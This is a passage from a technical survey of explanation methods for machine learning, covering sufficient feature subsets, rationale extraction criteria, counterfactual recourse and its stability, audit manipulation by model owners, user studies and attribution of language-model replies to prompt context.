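The opposing view is that a model's behavior on impossible combinations of feature values should not affect its explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this view to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management and object that unconditional draws evaluate the model at points that never occur in the data. This can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

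The choice between independent and conditional draws also affects necessity. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* allows any fill-in distribution. If a method redraws only the refused applicant's collateral feature, independently of her other features, her chance of approval rises from 0 to 1/2. If it draws conditionally on those features, her chance stays at 0, because the missing report implies that she has no collateral.

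### Training a model to handle the gaps

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, define three kinds of sufficient subset by what happens to the other features:

- A *baseline* sufficient reason preserves the predicted class when the other features take fixed values.
- A *probabilistic* sufficient reason preserves it with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the other features come from a given distribution.
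- A *robust* sufficient reason preserves it for every input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on the subset and satisfies $\lVert z-x\rVert_p\le\epsilon$.

In the toy lender, a robust reason is an ordinary sufficient subset if $\epsilon$ is large enough to allow every combination of values. If $\epsilon$ is too small to change any feature from 0 to 1, the empty set is a robust reason.

Finding the smallest reason for an existing network is NP-hard for all three kinds, so Bassan and colleagues train the network to produce one along with its prediction. A second output gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the explanation contains the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network also processes a masked copy of the input, in which the other features have new values. The loss is

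$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels, the second penalizes a change of prediction on the masked copy, and the third penalizes the sum of the scores. To find robust reasons, an adversarial search picks the new values most likely to change the prediction.

The table shows results on MNIST digits. The last three columns give the share of images for which the selected pixels preserved the prediction. The first three methods explain a normally trained network.

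| Method | Pixels selected | Small changes (robust) | Random values (probabilistic) | Zeros (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |
| Trained for small changes | 1.4% | 99.3% | – | – |
| Trained for random values | 0.7% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Trained for zeros | 23.7% | – | – | 96.5% |

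For the normally trained network, the pixels that Anchors selects preserve the prediction for 91% of images when the other pixels are random, but for only 16% when they are black, even though black is the normal background of these images. A single sufficiency score therefore depends on how the model handles a particular kind of masking as well as on which pixels matter.

The high scores in the robust column are less impressive than they look, because each pixel outside the subset could change by at most 0.12. If changes that small can't flip a prediction, any subset passes.

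The network trained for random values needs only about five of the 784 pixels. Five pixel values can hardly identify a digit, so the choice of pixels probably carries much of the information, as it did when L2X encoded digits with a single pixel. None of the three scores would reveal this. The definition of a probabilistic reason also allows conditional draws, but the experiment used uniform random values, which produce images unlike any real digit.

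On text, the trained explanations were longer than those from Anchors. For film reviews, the network trained on random replacement words selected 50% of the words and preserved the prediction in 96% of cases, while Anchors selected 1% and preserved it in 89%. When a mask token replaced the other words, Anchors preserved the prediction in 40% of cases. A network trained with that token selected 29% of the words and preserved the prediction in 98% of cases.

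Explaining a prediction took well under a second, compared with two to four minutes for the other methods on ImageNet photographs. But training takes at least twice the usual computation, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.7 percentage points. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training to networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. On four event logs, the explanations were sufficient more often than those from Anchors, with no loss of accuracy.

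### The case against maximum mutual information

Rationale extraction usually trains a selector to pick the words that carry the most information about a text's label. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) pointed out that several parts of a text may correlate strongly with the label although only one is a plausible explanation. Since 2023, Wei Liu and co-authors have proposed replacements for the information criterion itself.

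Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, trace misleading correlations to the data and to the selector. In the data, beers from a good brand tend to both smell and taste good, so comments on taste help to predict a review's rating for smell. The selector can create correlations through encoding, for example by picking a dash in every negative review and in no positive one.

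In the worked example, the tone of the taste comments and the tone of the smell comments each match the brand 90% of the time. The smell comments also match the smell rating 90% of the time. When a taste comment is positive, the smell rating is therefore positive 75.6% of the time. The table shows how three possible selections score, in bits, under the usual criterion and the first two replacements.

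| Words selected | Information about the rating | Information left in the other words | Information lost by removing the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| comments on smell | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| comments on taste | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| irrelevant words | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

A selector that reached the true maximum of the first column would choose the comments on smell. But a selector could start on irrelevant words, improve its score by moving to the comments on taste, and get stuck there.

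The first replacement, *minimum conditional dependence* (MCD), minimizes the second column. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label does not influence the text, a selection includes every direct cause of the label exactly when it blocks every path in the causal graph between the label and the other words. But the first two columns always have the same sum:

$$I(Y;X_{\bar S}\mid X_S)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;X_S)$$

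With exact probabilities, MCD therefore ranks selections in the same order as maximum mutual information, so any improvement must come from how the networks learn. MCD's predictor also trains on full texts, which gives the selector better feedback.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, proposed a criterion that does change the ranking. *Maximum remaining discrepancy* (MRD) looks for words whose removal changes the predicted label distribution the most:

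$$\max_S\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{\bar S})\big)$$

Comments on taste now score no better than irrelevant words, so training does not push the selector toward them. The average of this score over texts is the quantity in the third column, which is also the conditional information that Tan later used for images. It therefore has the same weakness with exact copies.

The other two papers concern problems that can arise without misleading correlations in the data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the selector in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They had it pick a random tenth of each beer review. A predictor trained on full reviews classified about 58% of these snippets correctly, while one trained on the snippets reached about 95%. They conclude that the second predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But it did much worse on new reviews,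 so it may have memorized the training snippets. The 58% is also ambiguous, because a model trained on full reviews may handle fragments badly even when they contain some sentiment.

In a second, more direct test, they trained an attacker to select words that made the predictor give the wrong label, and it succeeded very often. Their method, A2I, trains the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, which reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%.

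Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, identify a problem of diminishing returns. If a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much, either statement is enough to show the sentiment, and the other adds little information. To measure this, they replaced some of the words that people had marked as evidence in beer reviews with random words from the same review. Accuracy improved quickly until about 60% of the marked words were present, and more slowly after that. Their method, N2R, instead selects words that produce a large internal vector in the predictor, on the theory that a network responds with values close to zero to input it has not learned to use.

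Diminishing returns also result from correlation. If two features are independent, learning one never reduces the average information that the other provides. Whether diminishing returns are a fault is debatable, since a brief explanation should leave out a redundant statement. But the human annotators mark redundant statements too, and explanations score higher in the experiments when they agree with the annotators.

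The table gives each method's largest gain on the beer reviews in the main experiments, which used small recurrent networks. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected.

| Method | Text datasets | Largest F1 gain on beer reviews | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 3 beer, 1 hotel | 13.7 points (aroma) | best earlier method |
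| MRD | 3 beer, 3 hotel | 10.4 points (palate) | MCD |
| A2I | 3 beer, 3 hotel | 9.0 points (appearance) | standard method without A2I |
| N2R | 2 beer, 2 hotel | 5.6 points (appearance) | A2I |

Typical gains were smaller. In 11 of MRD's 18 settings, its lead over the best earlier method was below two points, and in one setting it was a point behind. The standard method's score also varies greatly between comparisons. With about 10% of the words selected for beer appearance, it scored 23.6 in the 2023 comparison and 60.0 in the 2024 one. MCD scored 63.9 in both, so most of its apparent advantage in that setting disappeared. The methods in these experiments also explain labels in the data, so a higher F1 does not show that a selection reflects what an existing model uses.

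### Changing one copy without the other

Better training can fix a selector that gets stuck or learns a code, but it cannot determine which of two identical features a model uses. Swapping the collateral and reports columns would leave the dataset unchanged, so no criterion based on the data alone can determine which one the lender uses. Finding out requires running the model on inputs where the two columns differ, and the data contains none.

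The counterfactual (1,0,1,0), which adds collateral without a report, is one of these inputs. The toy lender's explicit rule determines the decision for this input, but a model trained on past decisions would have no examples of it. The four rules in the next table all approve anyone with both a job and a guarantor, and differ only in the other way to get approved. They all make the same decision for every applicant in the data.

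| Other route to approval | Add collateral only | Add a report only | Add both |
|---|---|---|---|
| collateral | approve | refuse | approve |
| report | refuse | approve | approve |
| collateral and report | refuse | refuse | approve |
| collateral or report | approve | approve | approve |

Training could produce any of these rules, and test accuracy would not reveal which. A flip still describes the resulting model correctly, but the model may rely on that feature only by accident of training. The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the training method can matter. The lasso penalty tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group, while the elastic net penalty spreads the weight across the group, so two similarly accurate models can respond to different genes.

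### Counterfactuals that stay near the data

A search can avoid such inputs by requiring the counterfactual point to be plausible:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\quad p(x')\ge\rho$$

Here $p(x')$ is the probability or density of the point under the data, and $\rho$ is the minimum allowed value. Since $p$ is usually unknown, a method can instead consider only real inputs, penalize points far from them, or search the outputs of a generative model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar restriction for Shapley values, where missing features are filled in only with combinations that the data support.

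For the refused applicant, any positive $\rho$ up to 1/8 rules out (1,0,1,0). The remaining minimal changes are to add a guarantor, giving (1,1,0,0), or to add both collateral and a report, giving (1,0,1,1). The second explanation names a feature that the lender ignores, so the correlation problem returns. The restriction also breaks the tie between guarantor and collateral. If distance is the number of changed features, adding a guarantor is now the only closest counterfactual, because adding collateral means adding the report too.

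The same thing happens to sufficient subsets. If only inputs that occur in the data count, the minimal flipping subsets are {2} and {3,4}, and the minimal sufficient subsets are {2,3} and {2,4}. Each list still consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. The copied feature had made the information objective and the logical definition disagree, but now they agree again, because a subset is sufficient exactly when it leaves zero entropy. However, neither distinguishes collateral from the report.

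No choice of distance or search algorithm avoids this trade-off, because a method can distinguish the two features only by running the model on inputs that never occur.

*Relative Feature Importance* (2020) makes the choice explicit by letting the user decide which features to condition on when redrawing another. Whether a feature counts as relevant depends on which ones the user picks. If the method redraws collateral without conditioning, many decisions change, so collateral is important. If it redraws collateral given the report, the value never changes, so collateral has no importance relative to the report.

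Real correlations are rarely exact, so the threshold $\rho$ matters. Suppose the report matches collateral for 99% of applicants, whatever their other features. The lack of a report still gives 0.986 bits about the refusal, almost as much as before. But (1,0,1,0) now has a probability of 0.125%, or about one applicant in 800. The search can change collateral alone if $\rho$ is below 0.125%, but must also change the report if $\rho$ is higher.

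One compromise is to search near the data and then simplify the result. The search might return (1,0,1,1), and the check that Ignatiev and colleagues applied to DiCE's points would show that collateral alone guarantees approval. The applicant then gets a plausible example and learns which part of it is enough for approval. For a learned model, however, the check depends on inputs outside the data, where the model's outputs may be arbitrary.

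## Stability, recourse and what people can do with an explanation

*Recourse* is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. For example, a refused applicant who learns that a guarantor would have reversed the decision will probably look for a guarantor. The advice should point toward a change that works, and two people with nearly the same details should get nearly the same advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no method can meet both requirements.

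### Two exits from the same refusal

Their running example is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out enough from the background. The idea came from van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, which failed for reasons he couldn't work out. Someone with a rejected photo can make the background lighter or darker. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, on a scale where the site accepts any photo with $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$. Suppose the user can change $x$ by at most 1.5.

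| Rejected photo | Darker background works | Lighter background works |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ between −1 and −0.5 | yes | no |
| $x$ from −0.5 to 0.5 | yes | yes |
| $x$ between 0.5 and 1 | no | yes |

An explanation gives a number $\varphi(x)$, negative for "darker" and positive for "lighter". It has to be negative at $x = -0.7$ and positive at $x = 0.7$. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and zero means no change, even though the user could fix every photo in that range. Useful advice must therefore jump from "darker" to "lighter" without passing through zero.

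With $d$ features, $\varphi(x)$ is a vector with one weight per feature. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs that the person can reach and that improve the outcome enough. Reachable inputs lie within a distance $\delta$ and respect any further limits, such as a fixed age. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some } \alpha>0 \text{ and } y\in T(x)$$

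The definition is easy to meet because only the direction counts. A method is *robust* if $\varphi$ is continuous. For any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is, under mild conditions, a continuous model for which no method has both properties. This theorem also applies to counterfactuals, because the difference $x'-x$ between the counterfactual point and the input is itself such a vector.

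Each method can guarantee only one of the two properties, continuity or recourse. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous but doesn't always give recourse. For the model $f(x)=x^2$ it returns $2x$, which is zero at $x=0$, even though moving in either direction would raise the output. The nearest counterfactual always gives recourse if any is within reach, so it must be discontinuous for some models. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on opposite sides of the center get opposite advice, however close together they are.

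### Ways around the theorem

The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. The nearest accepted point is then unique and moves smoothly with the input. The linear lending rule from earlier, which approves anyone with $3x_1+x_2\ge5$, meets this condition. But few models are this simple, and adding one squared feature can bring the conflict back.

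Another option is to accept the jumps, since exact ties are rare. Erdős showed in 1945 that the points with more than one nearest exit have zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues reply that the number of people affected can still be large, because everyone near a tie has a close neighbor who gets different advice. For example, the photos at −0.01 and 0.01 look the same, but one user gets the advice "darker" and the other gets "lighter".

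A more abstract description can also help. "Increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected photo, but the user has to work out how.

Finally, a method can return a set of options instead of one. The photo at $x=0$ then gets both exits. The set still gains or loses an option at −0.5 and 0.5, but neighboring photos always have at least one option in common. However, this makes the explanation longer, since a prediction can have over a hundred equally close counterfactual points.

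### Selected subsets jump too

The theorem applies to explanations that give a direction, and a selected subset of features doesn't give one. If only the background can vary, "the brightness of the background" is the same explanation for every rejected photo. It is stable because it omits whether to lighten or darken the background, which the user needs to know.

A selector that returns different subsets of features for different inputs must switch abruptly at some point as the input changes, because one feature cannot turn gradually into another. In a method like L2X, the list of the top $k$ features changes abruptly even if the scores used to choose them vary smoothly.

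The best explanation under the information objective can also change abruptly even if the model and the input stay the same, because the ranking of the refused applicant's two missing items depends on how common collateral is. The two items tie when 25% of applicants have collateral, so if that share falls from 26% to 24%, the best one-feature explanation switches from the missing collateral to the missing guarantor.

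Exact sufficient subsets are more stable in one respect, because each applies to every input that shares the subset's values. The lack of a guarantor and collateral explains the refusal of both (1,0,0) and (0,0,0), whereas adding a guarantor helps only the first applicant. A method can still give the second applicant a different minimal subset, the lack of a job and collateral, so this stability depends on how the method chooses among correct subsets.

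### Models that mislead the search

A gradient-based search can stop at a distant counterfactual when a closer one exists. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how a model's owner could exploit this. In their scenario, the owner wants to favor one group, and an auditor checks whether counterfactuals are equally far away for both groups.

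The model's owner trains it so that counterfactual searches from people's real data end at similar distances for both groups. The same training finds a small change to the data that makes the search end much closer to its starting point. In one example, the change was half a year's difference in a man's age. The owner can then secretly apply the change before running the search for members of the favored group.

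The table shows average distances for data on US communities. The model predicts violent crime, and the audit compares majority-black communities with the rest.

| Search method | Majority-black | Others | Others, after the secret change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Sparse version of Wachter's method | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
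| Search guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the original, which scored 81.2%. Running the model on a counterfactual would not expose the deception either, because the counterfactual does flip the prediction. It falsely implies, however, that no smaller change would have worked. An exact search could expose this by finding the closest point that flips the prediction and proving that it is the closest, but such searches are slow for large networks.

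Slack and colleagues also tested simpler defenses. Starting Wachter's search from a randomly altered copy of the input cut the owner's advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, and the model trained against this defense was only 75.3% accurate. Searching over fewer features and using smaller networks also weakened the attack. The attack assumes the owner knows which search method the auditor will use.

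*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if the model could be any continuous function, counterfactuals without some guarantee of stability are not informative about it. A guarantee that the new prediction will hold if one feature is raised further is not enough to make them informative.

### When the model changes

Even when nobody has manipulated the search, a small shift in the decision boundary can invalidate the nearest counterfactual, because it lies just across that boundary. For example, a lender might retrain its model while an applicant is still saving up for collateral, and the new model might reject the applicant even with the collateral.

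In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for five neural networks on each of four datasets, then tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. Small random shifts in the weights altered 0.95% of test predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. The table shows how often the counterfactuals stayed valid across all types of change, and how much people would have to change to reach them. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of median absolute deviation.

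| Method | Breast cancer: still valid | Distance | Home credit: still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, which guards against small weight shifts | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbor in the data | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RobX, which moves toward stable training examples | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX with a stricter threshold | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

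More reliable counterfactuals usually require larger changes to the input. On the home credit data, RobX's counterfactuals required more than twice as much change as those from Wachter's method. APΔS was an exception on that data, with counterfactuals that were both close to the input and reliable. But on the breast cancer data, its counterfactuals remained valid under 94% of small weight shifts and only 11% of retraining runs from a new random start. Its formal guarantee covers only small weight shifts, so a lender that regularly retrains from scratch could not rely on it.

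A lender may also have several models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that counterfactuals for one model often fail on the others. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how hard it is to satisfy all of them, using 24 linear models of German credit data. The test covered applicants whom at least half the models rejected, and each applicant could change their standardized features by a distance of up to 2.

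| Requirement | Share of cases where it can be met |
|---|---|
| A change that satisfies one given model | 92.5% |
| A change for each of the 24 models, possibly different | 64.4% |
| One change that satisfies all 24 models | 57.2% |

Most of the drop comes from models that the applicant cannot satisfy with any change within the budget, and only 7.2 points come from requiring a common change. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's search found a common change in 99.7% of cases.

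Advice that satisfies a known list of models can still fail on others. In a test with 12 neural networks and a budget of 3, the search satisfied all 12 for 94% of applicants, but all 50 new networks for only 20%. A method that looked for the nearest point accepted by the 12 did equally well on those networks but never satisfied all 50 new ones. Such points lie close to the decision boundary, where a new model is most likely to give a different decision.

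### A flip is not yet advice

Even if the model stays the same, a counterfactual gives feature values that would change the prediction, but not the actions a person could take to reach them. Holding some features fixed keeps the search from returning impossible changes, and replacing distance with a measure of effort can account for how hard each change is.

Side effects, where changing one feature also changes another, are harder to handle. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which brings the total to $225,000.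 The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

Side effects can also make the advice fail. A model of rice yields might recommend planting at a higher altitude, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 meters, the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the listed features leads to the counterfactual point in general only if those features do not influence any others. They therefore search for the cheapest *action* instead of the nearest point:

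$$\min_{A}\; \text{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\big(x^{A}\big)\neq f(x)$$

Here $x^{A}$ is the person's input after the action $A$ and all its side effects.

Calculating $x^{A}$ requires a causal model, with an equation for how each feature depends on the others. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, 2020) prove that, if an action has side effects, only the true equations can guarantee recourse in general. They construct two causal models that agree on all observations and all experiments but predict different results of the same action for the same person, so no amount of data could show which is right. Karimi and colleagues instead propose looking for actions that succeed with high probability.

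### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Recourse can also fail because people act on it, which changes the data used to retrain the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens job applicants partly by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Good programmers tend to be active there, so the recommendation to a rejected applicant may be to become more active. If many applicants use tools that fake this activity, it stops being a sign of skill. The retrained model then no longer relies on it, and applicants who followed the advice are rejected again.

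They compare three kinds of recourse, each of which looks for the cheapest change that meets a different condition:

| Kind of recourse | Condition |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The current model accepts the changed input. |
| Causal | The current model probably accepts the person after the action and its side effects. |
| Improvement-focused | The person probably becomes qualified after the action. |

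The first two kinds can recommend changing a mere sign of qualification, such as GitHub activity. The third recommends changing only its causes, such as training. In a simulation based on college admissions data, König and colleagues refitted the model on data of which one third came from people who had followed the advice. Acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for the first two kinds and did not change for the third. The simulation put the first two at a disadvantage, because it assumed that changing the sign took less effort than changing the cause.

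Recourse can fail even when people act on causes. In one constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them. Everyone it rejects lacks both a degree and autonomy, an unobserved trait. If these people follow a recommendation to get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up 20% of the data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

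### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Engineers can use both kinds of explanation for purposes other than recourse. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are removed. A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome.

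In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to cause it, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because the second set is still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does, although those two alone could not cause it. An engineer can produce more examples of the failure by keeping 3, 5 and 6 and varying the rest of the scene, and can start with 1 and 3 when looking for a way to prevent it.

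The engineer cannot, in general, use the exact duality between sufficient and contrastive subsets to derive one list from the other here. An extra obstacle can make a car steer away from a crash, so adding an obstacle to a sufficient set may make it insufficient. The definition of necessity is also weaker than it sounds, because a crash into a different obstacle counts as a changed outcome.

Yaacov and colleagues then used necessary explanations to search for similar scenes without the original crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. In the simpler of two simulators, both this method and random search always succeeded within 400 runs, but the method's scenes stayed closer to the original. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, their average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 1.03 for random search and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs.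 In the harder simulator, the method also succeeded more often than the other two.

### What people understand and what they like

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them understand the model. The test in which people inferred sentiment from the ten words L2X selected measured something close to understanding, while the radiologists' rankings measured expert judgment. Neither evaluation compared selected features with counterfactuals.

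Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual with causal explanations. They asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation gives a reason for the decision ("because he drank too much"), while a counterfactual one gives a change that would have led to a different decision ("if he had drunk less"). People who read counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than people who read no explanation, but no more accurately than people who read causal explanations. Even so, readers of counterfactuals were more satisfied with their explanations than readers of causal ones, and trusted them more.

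Celar and Byrne (2023) found a similar split in four experiments with 731 people, reported in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains*. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the system's decisions no better with them. Counterfactuals did improve accuracy more when participants made their own decisions. This may be because a counterfactual makes people think about both the real situation and an alternative.

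Explanations can also persuade people to accept bad advice. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated diabetes management assistant that explained its advice with either examples or a short rule contrasting the advice with the alternative. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

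Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, had more than 200 people rate counterfactuals on qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust, and modeled how these ratings relate to overall satisfaction. Such ratings can help a developer choose between two counterfactuals, but the experiments by Byrne and her co-authors suggest that they are a poor guide to how well people can predict the model's output.

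### The legal standard

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so that the person can express her point of view and contest the decision. A detailed description of every step in the computation does not meet this requirement.

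The national court may accept an account of how different data would have changed the result. Such an account covers more than the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. If the toy lender mentioned only collateral, the refused applicant would not learn that it had also counted the lack of a guarantor against her. That could matter if she had a guarantor and the lender's records were wrong.

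The standard concerns a decision already made. The ruling does not require the company to say which changes the person can make, or to approve her after she has made them. But a company that regards the information as a trade secret must still give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

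## Applying both objectives to language models

A language model takes a prompt and generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both objectives still apply, but someone has to decide what counts as the prediction, a feature and a flip. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. Changing the prompt and rerunning the model measures its behavior, whereas a self-written explanation is only more output and can leave out what mattered. Llama 3, for example, omitted the sentence that determined which adjective described the movie.

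### One prompt under both objectives

We can describe the toy lender's refused applicant in a prompt: "She has a steady job. She has no guarantor. She has no collateral. Should the lender approve the loan? Answer yes or no." Suppose a language model answers "no" with probability 0.96. We treat each sentence about the applicant as a feature and test it in two ways, by deleting it and by reversing it ("no guarantor" becomes "a guarantor"). The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

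| Sentence | Probability of "no" if deleted | Drop in log-probability (bits) | Probability of "no" if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| job | 0.98 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| no guarantor | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| no collateral | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| no guarantor and no collateral | 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.02 |

The third column is for the information objective. It compares the log-probability of the original answer with and without each sentence, and by this measure the missing collateral matters most. The last column is for the counterfactual objective. Adding either a guarantor or collateral makes "yes" the more likely answer, so each change is a minimal flip.

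Deleting either sentence alone leaves "no" as the more likely answer. Deleting both produces a "yes", but it removes the facts rather than changing them.

If removing a sentence meant averaging the model's predictions over the sentences that could have appeared in its place, the drop in the answer's log-probability would be the pointwise information that the sentence gives about the answer, conditional on the rest of the prompt. Deleting the sentence instead produces another ordinary prompt, and the model may respond to the omission itself. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder raises the same problem as choosing a fill-in distribution for tabular data.

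### Which output to explain

A yes-or-no answer is a single token, but a reply can run to several paragraphs. For a reply $R$ with tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, a context $C$ and a question $Q$, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_i p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

To explain one statement in the reply, a method can keep the earlier part of the reply fixed and multiply only the probabilities of that statement's tokens. This can hide the statement's dependence on the prompt. If the reply begins "She has no collateral" and continues "so the lender should refuse", the continuation may stay likely after we delete the collateral sentence from the prompt, because the reply has already repeated it. The same problem arises when a model reasons at length before its final answer.

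The probability of the exact wording can also fall when the meaning stays the same, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses two measures. The first is the average log-probability per token of the original reply. The second is an automatic score of how similar in meaning the original reply is to a new one generated from the reduced prompt.

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) instead compares the full distribution of possible replies before and after deleting a sentence. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In our example, the divergence is 0.15 bits for the collateral sentence and 0.05 bits for the guarantor sentence. It is never negative, so, unlike the drop in log-probability, it does not show that the job counted against a refusal.

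Flips are also harder to define for longer replies. For a math problem, flipping the answer to one particular number is much harder than flipping it to any number other than the original. Two free-text replies can mean the same thing without sharing any words, so most counterfactual tests use tasks with short answers.

### Attributing a reply to parts of the prompt

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for the parts of a context that led a model to generate a statement. These parts need not support the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, nothing in the context supports the claim, but deleting the misread sentence should make the claim less likely.

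Deleting one sentence at a time takes one run of the model per sentence. It can also miss a fact that the prompt states twice, because deleting either mention may change nothing. ContextCite deletes random subsets of sentences instead and fits a simple model to the results:

1. It draws random subsets of sentences to keep, with every subset equally likely.
2. For each subset, it computes the probability $p$ that the model would generate the original reply, and converts it to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
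3. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

Log-odds suit a linear model because they have no upper or lower limit. In our example, deleting the guarantor sentence divides the odds of "no" by 6, and deleting the collateral sentence divides them by 16. Deleting both divides them by 96, which is 6 × 16, so the two effects add exactly in log-odds. They do not add in log-probability, where the separate drops of 0.26 and 0.68 bits sum to 0.94 but the joint drop is 2.26. If a fact is stated twice, a linear fit would give each mention about half the credit.

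The penalty works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to fit a good linear model of a 98-sentence context.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose two tests for attribution scores. The first deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the reply falls. The second checks whether the scores correctly rank the effects of random deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses both tests. Neither requires human judgments of which sentences should matter. However, a method does well on both by predicting the effects of deletion, which can differ from the effects of changing a fact.

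*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores single tokens instead. A token's score is the log-ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability without the information from that token. This is close to the conditional pointwise information described above.

### Scoring the information in a written reason

A written reason may contain facts that are not in the prompt, so deleting parts of the prompt cannot measure what it adds. REV, a score that Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) introduced, estimates how much new information a written rationale $r$ gives about a label $y$. It compares the rationale with an empty one, $b$, which merely restates the input and the label as a sentence. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

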